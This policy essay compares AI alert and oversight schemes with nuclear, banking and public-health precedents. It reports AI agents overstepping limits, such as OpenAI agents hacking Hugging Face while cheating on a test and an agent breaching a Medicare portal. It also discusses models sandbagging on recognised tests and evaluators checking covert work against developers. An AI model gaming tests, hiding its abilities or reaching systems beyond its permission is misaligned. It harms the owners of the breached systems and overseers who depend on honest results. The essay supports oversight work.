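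A government could offer AI developers something similar by paying for the outside evaluation and some of the computing time lost during a short pause it ordered. It would have to pay only for prompt reports, or companies might profit from taking risks and then announcing them. Money would not fully compensate a developer that fell behind its rivals, so any pause should also apply to other companies whose systems had reached the same level. Employees also need protection, because they may notice the danger before their managers are willing to report it.

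## Where the comparison with AI fails

Payments and penalties can encourage a company to report a danger, but they can't give officials the independent view that a volcano observatory has. Rainfall doesn't change because the Met Office sets a threshold at 30 millimetres, but an AI developer knows where the thresholds are, builds the systems they measure and may lose money if those systems cross them. AI also differs from older dangers in its short record, its speed and how easily people can copy it, though each difference has at least a partial remedy.

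### Gaming and concealment

A developer can influence its own test results without lying. It can train a model on problems like those in the test, schedule the test after a product launch, or redefine a level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Developers have a fair case for some freedom to make changes, because a test can become useless within months. One compromise would be to require developers to report results under both the old and new definitions for six months after any change.

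Banks have gamed their measurements too. Some large banks estimate how risky their own assets are, and Mehta describes how they chose assumptions that lowered their capital requirements. The Basel Committee responded with an output floor, which requires a bank to count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method.

Mehta wants something similar for compute-at-risk, his measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do. Suppose a developer gives its model a score of 3 × 10²⁵, but a standard table gives 8 × 10²⁵. With the banks' percentage, the lowest score the developer could use would be

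0.725 × 8 × 10²⁵ = 5.8 × 10²⁵.

That is above 5 × 10²⁵, where the strictest safeguards began in his example. The floor limits what a developer gains from favourable assumptions, but it can't correct a flaw in the standard table.

A model can also distort its own test results. Mehta cites research showing that models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognise. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Nuclear rules offer little help with this problem because a reactor's water level doesn't change when an inspector is looking.

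Testers can watch how a model behaves in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test, or examine its internal workings. Until these methods are dependable, a bad result should be enough to raise an alert level, but lowering one should require more than a good result.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and accessed non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The government's own systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

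Most of the dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's account and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 84 |
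| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses the breach publicly | 97 |

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. But OpenAI did not know about the breach for roughly the first 58 of the 84 days before it informed the government. A reporting deadline that started when the company discovered the breach could have shortened the delay by at most about 26 days, while better monitoring of its agents could have shortened it by far more.

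According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it gave the agencies a full report, and now accepts that it waited too long to tell them what it knew. WHO's rules address the temptation to wait by requiring governments to report an event while they still know little about it.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee speed. Auditors found that Services Australia had been slow to report data breaches to the privacy regulator. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that in 117 of 165 cases over seven years, the agency took 50 days or more to report a breach after learning of it. Reporting deadlines need penalties, or at least someone who notices when an organisation misses one.

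### Evidence that only the company has

In the Medicare case, a government could in principle have found the evidence on its own servers, but it could not do that with AI research inside a company. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not examine, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

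Anthropic has an argument for secrecy that few companies in other industries could make. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment partly on safety grounds. He wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research could show others how to go faster. The argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to protect its commercial secrets. Bank supervisors handle a similar conflict by examining confidential records themselves, and a government could examine the redacted evidence the same way, without publishing it.

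### Thresholds without a record

Nobody has a record of AI research running out of control comparable to the record of rain in Devon, where it rains every winter, or of American banks, hundreds of which have fallen below their capital thresholds. Mengesha adds that AI harms often have no clear boundaries. If a model copied itself out of a company but then failed to improve itself, officials might not know which alert level applied.

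An uncertain threshold can also weaken cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate. AI developers who disagree about where the danger begins may similarly each wait for the others to act.

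Near misses can supply part of the record that AI lacks. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. If OpenAI released the details, researchers could calculate how often agents escape their limits and how quickly monitors catch them, but not how likely automated research is to cause a catastrophe.

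An alert system can work even when there are few past emergencies to learn from. No American nuclear plant has declared a General Emergency since the current four alert classes came into use, but engineers could set a threshold for one because they understand how a reactor core melts. AI researchers have no similarly reliable account of how automated research would run out of control.

### The limits of the instruments

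TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported a 2024 warning from METR's founder, Beth Barnes, that plans for AI safety might depend on tests that did not yet exist. METR has since developed a widely used measure called the time horizon. To calculate it, researchers find out how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then estimate the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate.

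Whether a model crosses a time-horizon threshold can depend on the success rate used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. It would have crossed a one-hour threshold at the 50% rate but not at 80%. The upper limit of the 50% estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

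Newer models exceed the measure's reliable range. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and that cheating by a model can change the result by a large factor. A 20-hour threshold would therefore be outside that range, and nuclear guidance advises plants against setting thresholds beyond what their instruments can measure.

Some measurements of AI also rely on AI. Anthropic used Claude to rate how much of its research is led by AI. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack said they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that these researchers had only six days on site. If investigators have more records than people can read, they need to check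 a random sample by hand to learn how often the AI agents are wrong.

Asking staff how much AI speeds up their work is no more reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's own estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up was also uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3. METR's index could overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow. An estimate this imprecise can justify closer inspection by officials, but it is weak grounds for stopping a company's research.

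### Levels crossed in weeks

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Over about six weeks that autumn, published estimates of the research speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Part of that rise came from adding data on unreleased models, so it does not measure how much research accelerated during those weeks, but it does show that an official who watches only released models may be months behind.

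Alert systems already exist for reactor accidents and missile attacks, which develop much faster than AI, so speed alone does not rule out an alert system for AI. These systems work quickly because instruments run continuously, staff are always on duty and most decisions are made in advance. The capital buffer is a poor guide to timing because it gives banks up to a year to comply. Mehta would measure AI progress over periods of weeks to a few quarters, and would have safeguards tightened at once after a dangerous test result.

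### Copies and competitors

Once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, no authority can be sure of recovering every copy. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, contrasts this with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. Mehta points out that a central bank can lend to banks as a last resort in a crisis, but nobody has a comparable tool against a spreading model.

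Health officials can slow the spread of a virus even though, like released or stolen model weights, it cannot be recalled. Governments might similarly restrict who can run a stolen model, because the most capable ones need expensive computers, though this will get harder as computing becomes cheaper. The most useful alert about weights comes before release or theft, when a company can still tighten its security.

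Competition creates a different problem. A town evacuated because of a volcano loses trade, but an AI developer that pauses may also lose its lead to rivals. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for this reason. thezvi replies that people had relied on the pledge, and that breaking it made it harder for developers and governments to trust each other in future. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, though companies risk little by supporting a slowdown in principle.

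Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and government agencies file plans stating what they would do in specified scenarios and what would trigger action. A company that failed to follow its plan could lose a bond. Developers could use such a registry to promise to pause if their main rivals did too. This would copy the most useful feature of the countercyclical buffer, which is that foreign regulators apply the same rate to their own banks. The registry would do little about a rival in a country that had not joined.

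### Why alerts work for banks and reactors

Companies also run banks and reactors, know more about them than officials do, and suffer when they announce bad news. Alerts work fairly well there because governments do not rely on the companies' goodwill:

- Plants must install and maintain the instruments that regulators require, so the evidence exists before anyone asks for it.
- The NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. Plant owners pay fees to the regulator but do not choose the inspectors.
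- American banks must file detailed financial reports every quarter, and larger ones need an outside audit. Everyone uses the same definitions, so supervisors can compare banks.
- Regulators can fine a company or close it, and knowingly filing a false report can be a crime.

These arrangements can still fail. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners saw many of its problems and did not force it to fix them in time.

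AI companies have so far had little obligation to let outsiders inspect their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with the American and British government testers as voluntary. The American testers found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Outsiders notice things that a company's own staff miss, but under a voluntary arrangement the company can end their access.

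### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The table compares the results with nuclear inspection.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
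| What they can see | The plant and its records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Material within each agreed scope |
| Whom they can question | Plant staff | Anthropic's staff | For Apollo and Transluce, mainly staff approved by OpenAI |
| What the public learns | The NRC publishes inspection reports | METR's findings, with some redactions | Varies by assessor |
| Power to compel changes | The NRC can fine the owner or shut the plant | None reported | None reported |

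Six METR employees were working inside Anthropic by 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it free use of their models.

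Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and that large banks get whole teams. His company sells security services, but his point about the volume of material is fair.

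Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture and also runs a joint business with it. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that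 OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say OpenAI's arrangements with assessors fall well short of Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an unapproved employee. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

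Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

thezvi's most important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An alert level means little if nobody confirms that the company has carried out the response. METR's role at Anthropic is closer to that of a resident inspector, but it too depends on the company's continued consent.

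### Which precedents fit which task

Nuclear emergency levels are the best model for events inside a company, such as stolen weights, a failed monitor or an agent that escapes its limits. Staff can observe these directly, and a rule can require them to report within hours. The nuclear system is also the best model for inspection.

Bank supervision suits the slower work of tracking how capable AI models are and how much research they do. Standard definitions, regular reporting, outside audits and limits on favourable assumptions would make the figures harder to manipulate. Prompt corrective action, which is triggered by a bank's capital ratio, is a poor model for AI research because such a late trigger could come after the decisive change. The countercyclical buffer's reciprocity could make a pause easier to accept, although the buffer's main indicator has no good equivalent in AI.

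WHO's notification rules suit incidents that cross borders, like the Medicare breach, because they require early reports and let officials use unofficial sources. Missile warning is a useful guide for ambiguous test results, which call for a second, independent measurement and, in the meantime, precautions that take little effort. Volcanologists' methods for combining expert opinions could help officials estimate the chance of a runaway acceleration, but the experts would need access to evidence that the companies now control.

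An AI model may detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do, and none of the precedents deals with a danger of this kind. Military intelligence comes closest, since rivals also conceal their abilities. But AI developers build the models they test, so they can look for concealment by inspecting a model's training and internal workings, a kind of access no intelligence agency has had to a foreign rival.
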